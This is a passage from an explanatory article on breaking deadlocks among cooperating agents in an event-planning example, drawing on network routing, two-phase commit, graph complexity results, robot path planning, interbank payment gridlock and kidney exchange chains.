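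Before releasing the $600 to D, the orchestrator should withdraw C's permission to spend it and then check that no request is outstanding. If it moves the money while C is sending a booking request, the company may spend it twice. The orchestrator must leave a reservation alone while its payment is in doubt, even if the reservation looks unused.

An agent can also hold a resource that it isn't using but still needs. In the dining philosophers puzzle, a philosopher with one fork isn't eating, so someone could give the fork to a neighbour without interrupting a meal. The neighbour eats and puts both forks down. If all the philosophers then reach for the fork on the same side again, they deadlock again.

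### Adding spare capacity

Designers of computer networks found that they could break deadlocks by keeping a small reserve. In a parallel computer, many processors exchange messages through a grid of routers. Each message travels as a packet, split into small pieces that follow one another through the grid. Each router has a few storage slots, called buffers, and a stopped packet keeps the buffers it occupies. If four packets meet around a square and each needs a buffer that the next one occupies, none can move.

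One remedy resembles cancelling a database transaction. Mohapatra (1998), in a survey of routing methods, describes a 1989 scheme that removes a packet that has been stuck for too long and resends it after a random delay. A 1994 scheme pads short messages with extra data, so that the front of a message reaches its destination before the sender finishes sending the end. Until then, the sender can still abort the message and resend it.

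Anjan and Pinkston (1995), in *An efficient, fully adaptive deadlock recovery scheme*, proposed DISHA, which discards nothing. Each router gets one extra buffer, which ordinary traffic can't use. Together, these buffers form a spare lane across the whole grid. When packets deadlock, recovery goes as follows:

1. A router counts how long a packet has been stuck. When the count passes a limit, the router treats the packet as deadlocked.
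2. The packet waits for a token, a signal that circulates among the routers. Only the packet that has captured the token may enter the spare lane.
3. The packet moves through the spare lane to its destination and leaves the network.
4. The buffers it occupied are now free, so the packet behind it can move, then the one behind that, until the whole loop has cleared.
5. The destination releases the token for the next stuck packet.

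Engineers call this progressive recovery, because every packet either moves forward or stays where it is. Freeing one packet is enough to free the rest of the loop. According to Mohapatra, deadlocks in such networks are rare, so restricting all traffic to prevent them can be wasteful. In simulations, DISHA performed better than schemes that restricted traffic this way.

A packet that exceeds the time limit can be mistaken for a deadlocked one when it is only delayed by heavy traffic, as Wang, Lin and colleagues note in *A Simple and Efficient Deadlock Recovery Scheme*. This does little damage because the packet still reaches its destination, but it occupies the spare lane, which a deadlocked packet may need. The token also slows recovery when several deadlocks occur at once, but without it, two packets in the spare lane could block each other and create another deadlock.

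Later versions of DISHA number the routers and let packets in the lane move only to higher-numbered ones. Several packets can then use the lane together without forming a loop, because a loop would need at least one move to a lower number. Wang and colleagues get the same effect by admitting only packets whose destination lies directly to the north. In their simulations, this worked about as well as the numbered version of DISHA and better than the token version.

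As spare capacity for the event, the company could keep a 150-seat meeting hall in its own building free for emergencies. D could confirm that address at once. D would have no contract to sign and wouldn't need a headcount, because the hall holds everyone on the guest list. Agent I could then send the invitations. If two stuck events needed the hall on the same day, one would have to wait or find another solution, like a second packet without the token.

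The hall works because it gives agent I the address it is missing. Extra money, more computing power or a sixth agent with the same instructions would also be spare capacity, but none of them would provide an address.

### Dropping the waiting step

The orchestrator can remove the blocked step from the plan. This is the simplest way to break the deadlock when nobody needs the step's output. If the manager had left the company and C could never get approval, the company could hold the event without a camera crew. The tickets, the emails and everyone else's work would stand.

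*CoAgent* automatically drops a step in one narrow case, when an agent tries to set a value that a later-ranked agent has already replaced. Had the agents acted in the agreed order, the later-ranked agent would have overwritten that change anyway, so the software records the change but never applies it to the live system.

Dropping a step doesn't help the agents that need its output. If the orchestrator removed the invitations, agent D would still be waiting for a headcount, and the company would be looking for a venue for an event with no guests. The orchestrator could instead remove the venue contract and move the event online, which would free agent I to send a web link in place of an address. But a person should make that decision, because it changes what the company is organising and leaves the two speakers with plane tickets they don't need.

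The orchestrator also has to check that the step is still only waiting. If C had already asked the camera crew to keep the day free, the crew might have turned down other work, and someone would need to tell them.

### Forcing a decision

A person or the orchestrator can also resolve the blocked step without the missing output. Database systems have long allowed this, because the usual method for coordinating a change across several databases can leave them stuck.

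The method is two-phase commit, in which one program, the coordinator, asks every participating database whether it can make its part of the change. A database that answers yes must be able to either commit the change or abort it, even after a crash. If all of them answer yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort. A database that has answered yes may not do either until it receives the coordinator's decision. Samaras, Britton and colleagues (1995), in *Two-Phase Commit Optimizations in a Commercial Distributed Environment*, call this state "in-doubt". The doubt here is about the coordinator's decision, whereas F's payment was in doubt because nobody knew whether it had already happened.

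If the coordinator crashes at this point, the databases keep their records locked until it recovers. Samaras and colleagues give the example of an airline whose records for several planes are locked this way. The coordinator will be down for two hours, and travel agents who want to sell tickets are complaining. The system operator forces the local database to commit, which unlocks the records. Later the operator learns that the rest of the transaction was aborted, and someone has to find and repair the inconsistencies.

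Engineers call such a forced choice a heuristic decision, though it may be only a guess. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* lists four ways it can go wrong.

| Name | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rollback | The coordinator tried to commit, but some or all participants had already aborted |
| Heuristic commit | The coordinator tried to abort, but all participants had already committed |
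| Heuristic mixed | Some participants committed and others aborted |
| Heuristic hazard | The outcome of some changes is unknown, and the known ones all agree |

A heuristic decision frees the blocked step without undoing completed actions, whether it forces a commit or an abort. A forced commit adds a committed action, and a forced abort discards only uncommitted changes. The parties can still end up with contradictory results.

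The same thing could happen to the event team. Suppose D has signed, and the manager wants to move the event from 12 May to 19 May if both the venue and the camera crew can change. The orchestrator asks D and C. Each gets its supplier to hold both dates, answers yes and waits for the decision. Then the orchestrator crashes. The suppliers want an answer, so D chooses 19 May and C chooses 12 May. Both agents are no longer blocked, but the camera crew is now booked for a week before the venue.

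The safeguard is to record every forced decision and compare it with the real one when it becomes known. Red Hat requires a participant to record its choice for this reason. If the two differ, the University of Washington course notes *Heuristic Commit* call for compensation. Samaras and colleagues recommend that an operator talk to the operators of the other systems before choosing, and a phone call between the people responsible for D and C would have prevented the mix-up over the dates. Forced decisions are still in use. Progress' *Understanding Heuristic Completion*, product documentation last updated in April 2026, describes how an administrator can force a stalled transaction to finish.

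Agents D and I are waiting for facts that don't exist yet, so a person with authority can set the number of guests instead of guessing it. The manager could limit attendance to 100. Agent D would then sign for 100 people, and agent I would offer places to the first 100 who reply. The company might still pay for empty chairs, but it could no longer have too many guests. An orchestrator could do the same only if somebody had given it the authority to turn guests away.

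### Whether a release can block someone else

If outputs only make conditions easier to satisfy, releasing one agent can't block another. This follows from the procedure for finding deadlocked agents, where, as before, agent $i$ joins the group that can proceed once the group contains at least $k_i$ of $N_i$, the participants that agent $i$ waits for.

Let $R_t$ be the group after round $t$ without the release, and $R'_t$ the group after round $t$ with it. A release that frees an agent puts it in the starting group, so $R_0 \subseteq R'_0$. Now suppose that $R_t \subseteq R'_t$ after some round. Any agent that would join next without the release satisfies

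$$|N_i \cap R'_t| \ge |N_i \cap R_t| \ge k_i,$$

so with the release it is in the group by the next round as well. By induction this holds in every round, and everyone who could proceed before the release can still proceed after it.

Giving D an estimated headcount puts D in the starting group with F and the manager. Agents I and C join in round 1, and B joins in round 2, once agents D and I are both in the group. This one release frees all three deadlocked agents. Dropping a deadlocked step can't block any more agents, because no agent that could proceed was relying on that step.

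The argument fails when the released step uses up something another agent needs. Suppose the company has $2,000 left, the camera crew charges $1,000, and the venue requires a $1,500 deposit. While D is waiting for a headcount, C can get the manager's approval and pay the crew. If the orchestrator gives D an estimate and D pays the deposit first, only $500 remains, and C can no longer pay the crew. This is still a release because it undoes no committed action, but it blocks C, which was free before.

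The inequality fails because C's condition, that at least $1,000 is left, was true before D acted and false afterwards. Two packets in DISHA's spare lane can block each other for a similar reason, since a buffer occupied by one is unavailable to the other. Conditions that depend on something not having happened cause the same problem even when no money is involved. For example, if another agent may negotiate with a second venue only until D signs, D's signature stops that agent.

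The orchestrator can look for such side effects before it acts by subtracting what the released step will use and checking every other agent's condition against what remains. It treats any agent that fails as newly blocked. In this case, paying the crew first doesn't help, because D would then have $1,000 for a deposit of $1,500. The two payments come to $2,500, so the company needs another $500, a cheaper venue or an event without cameras.

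## Choosing which step to release

An orchestrator can free agents D, I and B by giving D an estimated headcount, or by letting I send the invitations without an address. Either release is enough, so the orchestrator has to choose one. In a larger deadlock, it may have to release several agents, and it must first work out which combinations would free every agent.

### Release sets

A release set is a group of blocked agents whose release is enough to free all the others. To test a group $X$, the orchestrator adds it to the starting group and runs the procedure for finding deadlocked agents again, beginning from

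$$R'_0 = R_0 \cup X.$$

If nobody is left outside at the end, $X$ is a release set. For the event, D alone and I alone each pass this test, so the smallest release set has one member. B alone fails because neither D nor I needs anything from B.

For a small team, the orchestrator can test every possible group of agents, starting with single agents. Six agents form 63 groups, which a computer can check almost instantly. Forty agents form about a trillion, so a large team needs a faster method. Whether one exists depends on the kind of wait.

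| Agent | Waits for |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 5 |

**All-of waits.** If every agent needs everything it waits for, a release set must contain at least one agent from every loop. Otherwise, each agent in some loop would still be waiting for the next. One agent from each loop is enough, because an all-of deadlock always contains a loop, and every loop would have a released agent.

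The six agents form four loops: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The first and third loops share no agent, so the orchestrator must release at least two agents to break every loop. Each loop contains agent 2 or agent 5. Once the orchestrator releases those two, agents 1, 4 and 6 can proceed, followed by agent 3.

Finding the smallest such group is called the feedback vertex set problem. *Width Parameterizations for Knot-free Vertex Deletion on Digraphs* (Bessy, Bougeret and colleagues, 2019) credits Richard Karp with proving that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

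**Any-of waits.** Now suppose each agent needs only one of the outputs it waits for. Agents 4, 5 and 6 form a knot, since they wait only for one another. Agents 1, 2 and 3 don't, because agent 3 is also waiting for agent 4. Releasing agent 4 frees agents 3 and 5, then 2 and 6, and finally 1.

In general, the smallest release set has one agent from each knot. Each knot needs at least one because no agent outside it can help those inside. One is enough because a path of arrows leads from every blocked agent to a knot and, within it, to the released agent. A program can find all the knots in time proportional to the total number of agents and arrows. Carneiro, Protti and Santos confirm in *Deletion Graph Problems Based on Deadlock Resolution* that finding the smallest release set takes linear time for any-of waits and is NP-hard for all-of and k-of-n waits.

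They also found that choosing the fewest agents to cancel is NP-hard even for any-of waits. A released agent delivers its output, whereas a cancelled one leaves the others with fewer places to get what they need. For example, cancelling agent 4 would leave agents 5 and 6 still waiting for each other. It would also remove agent 3's only arrow out of the group of 1, 2 and 3, which would become a second knot. Bessy and colleagues warn that removing agents can create new knots, and that this is sometimes unavoidable.

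The problem is hard again when some waits are all-of and others any-of. Jain, Hajiaghayi and Talwar (2005), in *The Generalized Deadlock Resolution Problem*, studied which database transactions to cancel and showed that a single all-of wait among many any-of waits makes it hard even to guarantee an answer within a fixed multiple of the best one. This also holds for short loops, since the loops in their proof have only three members. They cite Gray's observation that deadlocks in practice come from loops of two or three.

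### Why the smallest set can be the wrong one

Jain and colleagues assign each transaction a cost for cancelling it. In their example, dining philosophers differ in how much they like spaghetti, and the best one to send away is the one who likes it least. A release cancels nothing, so its cost comes from what the freed step does next, including any new committed action and any later correction.

With all-of waits, agents 1, 3, 4 and 6 are also a release set. It is twice the size of the smallest set, but the orchestrator couldn't leave out any of the four. Suppose that releasing agent 2 or agent 5 means signing a contract with an expected loss of $3,000, while releasing any of the other four only means sending a message that costs $100 to correct. Releasing agents 2 and 5 would then cost $6,000, and releasing the other four would cost $400. With the costs reversed, the set of four would be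 far more expensive. An orchestrator that starts with all the deadlocked agents and drops the unnecessary ones could therefore end up with the expensive set. Jain and colleagues point out that such a set can cost arbitrarily more than the cheapest one.

For the event, both candidates have one member, so only cost can distinguish them. Suppose the $50 venue is no longer available and the only one left charges $200 per person. D would guess 60 guests and sign a $12,000 contract. The venue won't remove seats afterwards, but it will add them for $300 each. The company puts the chance of 60 guests at 50%, 45 guests at 25% and 75 guests at 25%. All probabilities here are illustrative.

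If 45 guests come, the company pays $3,000 for 15 empty seats. If 75 come, it pays an extra $100 for each of 15 late seats, or $1,500. The expected cost of guessing is

$$C_D = 0.25 \times 3000 + 0.25 \times 1500 = \$1{,}125.$$

If the orchestrator releases agent I instead, D signs a week later for the number who accept. Answering the guests' questions and sending the address in a second email takes $100 of staff time. There is a 30% chance that ten guests withdraw when they see the address, which leaves $2,000 worth of empty seats. The venue may also rent the room to someone else during that week, and the next-best venue would cost $5,000 more. If the chance of losing the room is $p$, the expected cost is

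$$C_I = 100 + 0.3 \times 2000 + 5000p = 700 + 5000p.$$

| Chance of losing the room | Cost of releasing D | Cost of releasing I | Cheaper release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,125 | $950 | I |
| 8.5% | $1,125 | $1,125 | Neither |
| 20% | $1,125 | $1,700 | D |

A more reliable guess can also change which step to release. Suppose the chance of losing the room is 5%, and records of earlier events raise the chance of exactly 60 guests to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the other two outcomes. Guessing would then cost $900, slightly less than sending incomplete invitations. Under the earlier contract, which let D change the number until a week before the event, a wrong guess would have cost almost nothing.

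### Criteria in use

Databases use simpler criteria. According to Apache, its Derby database cancels the transaction with the fewest locks, on the assumption that it has done the least work. This assumption can be wrong, because the transaction that has done the most work may have just exchanged many row locks for a single table lock. CS145's course notes *Deadlock Detection & Prevention* recommend cancelling the youngest transaction, because older ones are probably closer to finishing. Other methods consider priority, such as the one in *Priority and cost based deadlock victim selection via static wait-for graph*, listed on Google Patents.

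A database is choosing which transaction loses, while an orchestrator is choosing which step goes ahead, so the criteria need adapting.

| Criterion | Transaction a database cancels | Step an orchestrator could release |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The youngest | The one that has waited longest |
| Priority | The least important | The most urgent |
| Work at stake | The one with the least work to lose | The one that commits the company to least |
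| Agents freed | The one whose locks free the most others | The one whose output frees the most others |

The number of agents freed and the work at stake can favor releasing different agents. In the six-agent example with all-of waits, releasing agent 5 alone frees agents 4 and 6, while releasing agent 1 alone frees nobody else. But if agent 5 would sign a contract and agent 1 would only send a message, less is at stake in releasing agent 1.

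Robotics researchers have tried other ways of choosing. *LiveNet* (2024) lists systems that let the first robot to arrive go first, auction the right of way, or use a language model as the arbiter. It argues that such methods disturb the robots more than necessary. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) instead looks for the smallest change of speed that prevents or breaks the deadlock.

For agents, the size of the change to the plan is a poor guide to which step to release. Giving D the number 60 fills in only one blank in its instructions, but it commits the company to $12,000.

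### Preferring the release that is easiest to correct

When two expected costs are as close as $950 and $1,125, which one is lower depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. That favors the release whose consequences are easiest to correct. If agent I goes first, the company has actual replies before it signs anything, and it can fix a poor invitation with another email. If D goes first and only 45 guests come, the company has to pay for 15 empty seats whatever it learns later. To compare releases, the orchestrator can ask who could undo each new action, until when, at what cost, and what trace that would leave.

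Delay can also have irreversible effects. Once the venue has rented the room to someone else, an email can't get it back. Losing the room costs $5,000, while a wrong guess costs at most $3,000. The orchestrator therefore has to consider the effects of waiting when it decides whether to release agent I, even though I's emails are easy to correct.

Another weakness is that the estimates may come from the agents concerned. If D estimates the chance of losing the room, that estimate determines whether D goes first. D's instructions are only about the venue, so it may overstate the risk even if nobody meant it to. Auctions have the same weakness. The auctions that *LiveNet* lists use bidding rules fixed in advance, which help only if every participant follows them.

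The orchestrator can often get better figures from other sources, such as attendance records or the venue itself. It might also be able to buy protection against the delay. If the venue agreed to hold the room for a week for $200, releasing agent I would cost $900 no matter how many other customers wanted the room.

### When the same agent always gives way

A fixed criterion may select the same agent every time. A database transaction that is repeatedly cancelled may never finish, a problem called starvation. *Deadlock Recovers*, a University of Washington teaching slide, lists this among the problems of choosing a victim. os-ref's *Deadlock Recovery* suggests including the number of earlier rollbacks in the selection criterion, so that a program becomes less likely to be chosen each time it is rolled back.

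A released agent still gets to finish, but releasing the same agent repeatedly can keep affecting the same people. Suppose the company runs a similar event every month and always releases agent I. The same 120 people would get an incomplete invitation and a correction each month, and some might stop reading them. The orchestrator could add $200 to an agent's cost for each earlier release. With a 5% chance of losing the room, the orchestrator would release I in the first month, because I would cost $950 and D would cost $1,125. In the second month, I would cost $1,150, so the orchestrator would release D.

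The penalty should reflect a real harm, such as the loss of the guests' attention, because treating two programs equally is not a goal in itself. If the company expects the same deadlock every month, it would do better to change the instructions.

### Releases that recreate the deadlock

Some remedies end a deadlock only until the agents try again. Jain and colleagues therefore also looked for what they call permanent resolution, after which the remaining programs can't deadlock again, no matter what order they take their locks in.

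All-of waits can be checked by drawing a line from each program to every resource it holds or wants. If the lines form no closed ring, the programs can't deadlock, whatever order they run in. Five dining philosophers and their five forks form one ring. If one philosopher puts down a fork but still wants to eat, the lines to both forks remain and the table can deadlock again. If that philosopher leaves the table, the ring is broken and the other four can't deadlock.

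Jäger and Nebel, in *Decentralized Collision Avoidance, Deadlock Detection, and Deadlock Resolution for Multiple Mobile Robots*, describe a remedy that can restore the original deadlock. When two robots' planned paths conflict, one goes first and the other waits. If the waits form a loop, the robots try to reverse one of them, letting the waiting robot go first. But the reversed wait may complete a different loop. If the robots break the new loop by reversing the same wait again, the first deadlock returns. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, calls this a resolution loop.

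Jäger and Nebel prove that the reversals eventually stop. The other waits in the two deadlocks together form a larger loop, which the robots also try to break. If they break it by reversing a different wait or planning a new path, the reversals end. Otherwise, they detect the failure after a finite time and stop trying. A permanent deadlock is therefore still possible, though Jäger and Nebel consider it very unlikely in practice.

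Other work on robots offers stronger or weaker guarantees. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) uses rules of thumb that, according to the paper, may leave robots moving from one deadlock to another. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) presents a three-phase method and proves that the robots reach their goals without falling back into deadlock. The method covers only one category of deadlock, but no other category occurred in the paper's simulations and experiments.

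Robots in a resolution loop mostly lose time, but if each reversal led agent I to email a new date to 120 guests, they would receive a series of contradictory messages. The orchestrator should therefore check for repetition before it acts. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a path planner, flags a robot if its estimated distance to its goal keeps alternately rising and falling. It then considers a wider variety of moves, including sideways ones. An orchestrator could log every release together with the waits at the time. If the same waits recurred, it would try a different release or ask a person.

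### When several monitors act at once

Without a central orchestrator, the software monitoring D and the software monitoring I may both detect the loop. If one monitor releases D and the other releases I, the company signs for a guessed number and also sends out incomplete invitations, although releasing either step alone would have broken the loop. If each monitor chose at random, they would disagree half the time.

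A deterministic rule avoids this because it always gives the same answer for the same data. *HYDRA* (Lyu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a system where many computers keep copies of the same records and some of the computers may be dishonest. When transactions deadlock, each computer cancels the one with the smallest index, which can be a number computed from the transaction's contents. It repeats this until no deadlock remains and puts the cancelled transactions back in the queue. The honest computers work from the same records, so they cancel the same transactions without exchanging further messages.

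The rule has to single out one agent, as in "the philosopher in seat 1 gives way." A rule like "take the left fork" leads every philosopher to do the same thing, which is how the identical models in *DPBench* deadlocked.

The monitors also need the same data. If D's monitor put the chance of losing the room at 20% and I's monitor put it at 5%, the cost comparison would lead the first to release D and the second to release I. Separate monitors therefore work better with a ranking that people agreed on in advance, such as "incomplete invitations before contracts", using agents' names to settle ties. *Multi-Robot Local Motion Planning Using Dynamic Optimization Fabrics* (2023) similarly ranks robots by distance to their goals. The robots don't have to communicate the ranking if they all use the same rule and know one another's positions and goals. In a perfectly symmetric case, the ranking is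 random, so the robots have to share it.

Even when monitors agree on which step to release, they may each release it. De Mendivil (1999) writes in *A Distributed Deadlock Resolution algorithm for the AND model* that the main disadvantage of earlier methods is that they act on deadlocks that don't exist or that another program is already resolving. If both monitors released D with their own estimates, one might tell D to sign for 60 guests and the other for 70. Each release should therefore carry an identifier for the wait it ends, so that D acts on the first instruction and ignores the second.

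A deterministic rule can also cause starvation. If a transaction in *HYDRA* keeps its index when it returns to the queue, it will lose again whenever it deadlocks with the same transactions. *HYDRA* guarantees that every transaction eventually gets a response, but the response may be that it failed. Counting earlier losses would help, provided every monitor kept the same count.

People can also exploit a predictable rule. *HYDRA* notes that malicious users can deliberately create deadlocks, and concludes that this slows the system but doesn't make the honest copies disagree. The harm could be greater where a release commits money. If a venue knew that D would sign based on a guess after a week of deadlock, it could refuse to discuss prices until then.

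## Why interchangeable payments are easier to unblock than agents' actions

Banks face a version of the agents' problem every working day. They owe one another large sums, many can pay only after others have paid them, and nobody can take back a payment that has gone through. Central banks can still free the stuck payments without undoing any finished ones, and a short program can work out how. The method relies on dollars being interchangeable, which is seldom true of what agents wait for.

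### Final payments and queues

Large payments between banks usually pass through a system run by the central bank, where every participating bank has an account. These systems once used netting, adding up the day's payments and moving only the differences at the end. If bank A owed bank B 10 and B owed A 9, A paid 1. Netting needed little money, but one bank's failure before the final settlement could leave the others unable to pay. This danger became evident when Herstatt Bank failed in 1974, according to *Auction-based liquidity saving mechanisms* (Ates, Bech and colleagues, 2025). From the 1980s, central banks moved to real-time gross settlement.

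Under gross settlement, the system transfers the full amount of each payment as soon as the paying bank has the money. The payment is then final, meaning nobody can revoke it. It is a committed action, like agent F's purchase of the plane tickets.

Finality requires more money, because A now needs 10 where netting required 1. Holding money available for payments, which bankers call liquidity, is costly because central banks lend it during the day only for a fee or against collateral. Banks therefore keep little of it and rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002) reports that US banks sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, in August 2001. They held only about $15 billion in their accounts, so each dollar changed hands more than 100 times a day on average.

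If a bank lacks the money for a payment, the system can queue the payment. Each bank decides the order of its own queue, usually first in, first out.

### Settling a loop of payments together

Suppose banks A, B and C hold 2 each. A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes A 9. No bank can pay first, but the central bank can make all three payments at the same instant.

| Bank | Holds before | Pays | Receives | Holds after |
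|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 10 | 3 |

Every debt is now paid in full, and no account went below zero. If C owed only 5, the three payments could not settle together until A received 3 more, because A would pay 10 and receive 5, leaving it 3 below zero.

Bech and Soramäki (2001), in *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems*, call the loop with the debt of 9 a gridlock, because only the rule that payments settle one at a time blocks it. They call the loop with the debt of 5 a deadlock, because no set of queued payments can settle, even together, until someone adds money or more payments join the queue. Both loops are deadlocks by the definition used for agents D and I, since no bank can make its next payment alone.

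A gridlock can occur even when the banks have enough money in total. *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems*, an article by Bech and Soramäki for the Danish central bank, gives an example in which three banks hold 15, 5 and 10 kroner and can pay their debts one after another. If 5 kroner move from the first bank to the second, each bank holds 10 and none can make the first payment, although the total is the same.

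With many banks and long queues, the central bank needs a systematic way to find the payments that can settle together. The algorithm that Bech and Soramäki describe has three steps:

1. Put every queued payment in a batch.
2. Calculate what each bank would hold if the whole batch settled at once. If no bank would be below zero, settle the batch and stop.
3. Otherwise, choose any bank that would be below zero, take the last payment in its queue out of the batch, and return to step 2.

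Suppose A also owes B another 4, which A has put in its queue behind the payment of 10.

| Batch | A would hold | B would hold | C would hold | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four payments | −3 | 6 | 3 | Take out A's payment of 4 |
| The three payments in the loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | Settle them |

The payment of 4 stays in the queue, deadlocked until A, which holds only 1, gets 3 more. When C owes only 5 and there is no extra payment, the algorithm removes A's payment, which leaves B short, so it removes B's, which leaves C short, so it removes C's. The batch is then empty, which is how the algorithm detects a deadlock.

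The algorithm never takes out a payment that could have settled. To see why, let $y$ be any batch that would work, and suppose the current batch $x$ still contains all of it. Let $B_j$ be what bank $j$ holds, $S_j$ what it sends in a batch and $R_j$ what it receives. If $j$ would be below zero in the current batch, then

$$B_j - S_j(x) + R_j(x) < 0 \le B_j - S_j(y) + R_j(y).$$

Because $x$ contains every payment in $y$, bank $j$ receives at least as much in $x$ as in $y$. The inequality can then hold only if $j$ sends more in $x$ than in $y$. So $j$ has at least one payment in the current batch that isn't in $y$. The last payment in its queue must be one of these, so removing it leaves $y$ intact.

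The result therefore doesn't depend on which overdrawn bank the algorithm chooses, so no bank can complain that the choice favoured a competitor. It also follows that the final batch settles both the largest number of payments and the largest total value.

Keeping each bank's order makes the search easy. With 40 queued payments, the algorithm finishes after at most 40 removals. If the central bank could settle payments in any order, there would be about a trillion possible batches, and finding the best one would be NP-hard. But keeping the order can leave payments stuck. If A had put the payment of 4 ahead of the payment of 10, none of the four payments could settle, even though three could settle if A agreed to swap those two payments.

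The procedure for finding deadlocked agents works in the opposite direction, starting with the agents that can proceed alone. For the three banks with 2 each, it finds none that can proceed, whereas the payment algorithm finds that all three can if they act at the same time.

### Results with Danish and Finnish payments

Bech and Soramäki tested the algorithm on real payments from Denmark and Finland. They varied the amount of money in the system from just enough to settle every payment by the end of the day to enough to settle each one immediately.

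| | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Payments used | 64 days in late 1999 | The last 100 days of 2000 |
| Account holders | 146 | 13 |
| Money needed at the upper limit, as a share of payments | 37.2% | 27.4% |
| Money needed at the lower limit, as a share of payments | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| Time in gridlock at the lower limit, without the algorithm | 62% of the day | 15% of the day |
| Reduction in delay when money was scarce | Up to 50% | About 10% |
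| Gridlocks at the lower limit that it could clear completely | 11% | 20% |

The gains were smaller in Finland partly because about a third of the money came from banks in other countries. The simulation never queued those payments, so the algorithm couldn't match them with Finnish ones.

As the last row shows, most gridlocks cleared only in part. The remaining payments were deadlocked, so the algorithm shortened delays overall but increased the share of the day that each system spent in deadlock.

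The simulations also assumed that banks would send the same payments at the same times regardless of how much money they had or whether the algorithm was running. Bech and Soramäki acknowledge that banks would probably change their behaviour. Gridlock was not a pressing problem in Denmark either, since close to 80% of payments had settled by noon on a normal day. The central bank still included the algorithm in KRONOS, the system it opened in November 2001, as a precaution for days when money was scarce.

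### Adding money

A loan can clear the original loop without joint settlement, much as a spare buffer can clear a deadlock in a computer network. If the central bank lends C 7, C has 9 and pays A. A then has 11 and pays B, and B has 12 and pays C. C repays the 7, and the banks again end with 1, 2 and 3.

Fleischman and Dini (2020) explain in *Balancing the Payment System* when such a loan is necessary. If nobody has a record of the whole loop, one participant has to bring in outside money, which then passes around the loop as each participant pays the next. With a central record of all the debts, a loop in which everyone owes the same amount can clear without any money.

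The Federal Reserve added money on a huge scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks had damaged telephone equipment and closed offices in Lower Manhattan, so some large banks couldn't send payments. Money built up in their accounts while the banks they should have paid ran short.

McAndrews and Potter illustrate this with three banks. Banks A and B each hold $50, and bank C holds nothing. A owes B $50, B owes C $75, and C owes A $50. If B's systems fail after A has paid, B holds all $100 and C can't pay A. No algorithm can settle the remaining payments together because B can't send its instructions. But if C borrows $50, it can pay A immediately and repay the loan when B's $75 arrives.

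According to Neely (2001), the Federal Reserve had $45.5 billion in loans outstanding on 12 September through its discount window, which lends directly to banks, compared with an average of $59 million on the ten previous Wednesdays. Banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve reached $102 billion, more than five times their recent average. A week later, discount window lending had fallen to $2.6 billion.

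The loans left every settled payment in place. The Federal Reserve didn't have to repair the damaged systems or reconstruct the missing payments first, because a bank in C's position could use a dollar from the Federal Reserve just as well as a dollar from B.

### What the method needs

Things are fungible if any unit serves as well as any other of the same kind. To settle payments together, the central bank needs debts measured in a common unit, incoming amounts that offset outgoing ones, and recipients who don't care which particular units they get. Few outputs that agents exchange meet all three requirements.

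The algorithm subtracts what a bank sends from what it receives, which works because both are amounts of money. Agent D is waiting for a headcount and agent I for an address, and an address can't be subtracted from a headcount. Valuing each at $500 wouldn't help, because agent D still couldn't give the venue $500 in place of the number of guests.

Offsetting reduces how much of its own money each bank needs. A owes 10 but needs only 1 of its own, because the 9 from C covers the rest. Receiving an output doesn't reduce what an agent owes in the same way. Once agent I has the address, it still has to deliver the whole headcount. Money can also be split, while half an address is useless. In one of Fleischman and Dini's examples, a firm that owes 2 clears a loop by paying 1 now.

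Plane tickets aren't interchangeable, because each is issued in one passenger's name. Suppose one of the two speakers withdraws and the company invites someone else. The new speaker can't fly on the spare ticket, so the company is one ticket short even though it has as many tickets as speakers.

The amounts of bank debts are also known before anyone pays, so the central bank can calculate the result of a batch in advance. The event, by contrast, has no headcount or confirmed address yet. If agent D already had a confirmed address and agent I already had a headcount, but each had instructions not to hand over its output first, the orchestrator could collect both and pass them on together. That loop would resemble a gridlock. The actual loop is closer to a payment deadlock, because both outputs are missing and somebody has to supply one.

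### Swapping kidneys

Like agents' actions, kidneys aren't interchangeable, but hospitals can still clear loops of patients waiting for them. A patient's relative may be willing to donate a kidney but have the wrong blood group or tissue type. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that swap donors between patients in this position. If each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient, both patients can get a transplant.

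The programme has to find loops in which every donor is compatible with the next patient, rather than just add up how many kidneys each pair gives and receives. All the operations in a loop then have to happen at the same time. Suppose donor 1 gave a kidney to patient 2 on Monday and donor 2 backed out on Tuesday. Patient 1 would have no transplant and no donor left to offer in exchange, and surgeons couldn't undo Monday's operation.

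Because simultaneous operations are hard to organise, most kidney exchange programmes limit loops to two or three donor-patient pairs. A computer can quickly find the best set of swaps if loops contain only two pairs or can be any length, but the problem is NP-hard if the limit is fixed at three or more. The banks' algorithm doesn't have this difficulty, partly because it doesn't have to check whether one bank's money suits another.

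Hospitals can avoid simultaneous operations if someone gives a kidney without asking for one in return. This donor gives to patient 1, whose relative gives to patient 2, and so on down a chain. If a relative backs out, the next patient doesn't get the expected kidney but still has their own donor and can join another exchange. *Parameterized Algorithms for Kidney Exchange* (2021) says this is why some programmes let the operations in a chain happen at different times. *Small Representations of Big Kidney Exchange Graphs* (2016) adds that chains can therefore be longer than loops.

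People rarely broke these chains on purpose. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the National Kidney Registry in the United States carried out 344 chains between 2008 and May 2016, with 1,568 transplants. Of those chains, 20, or about 6%, ended because somebody went back on a promise.

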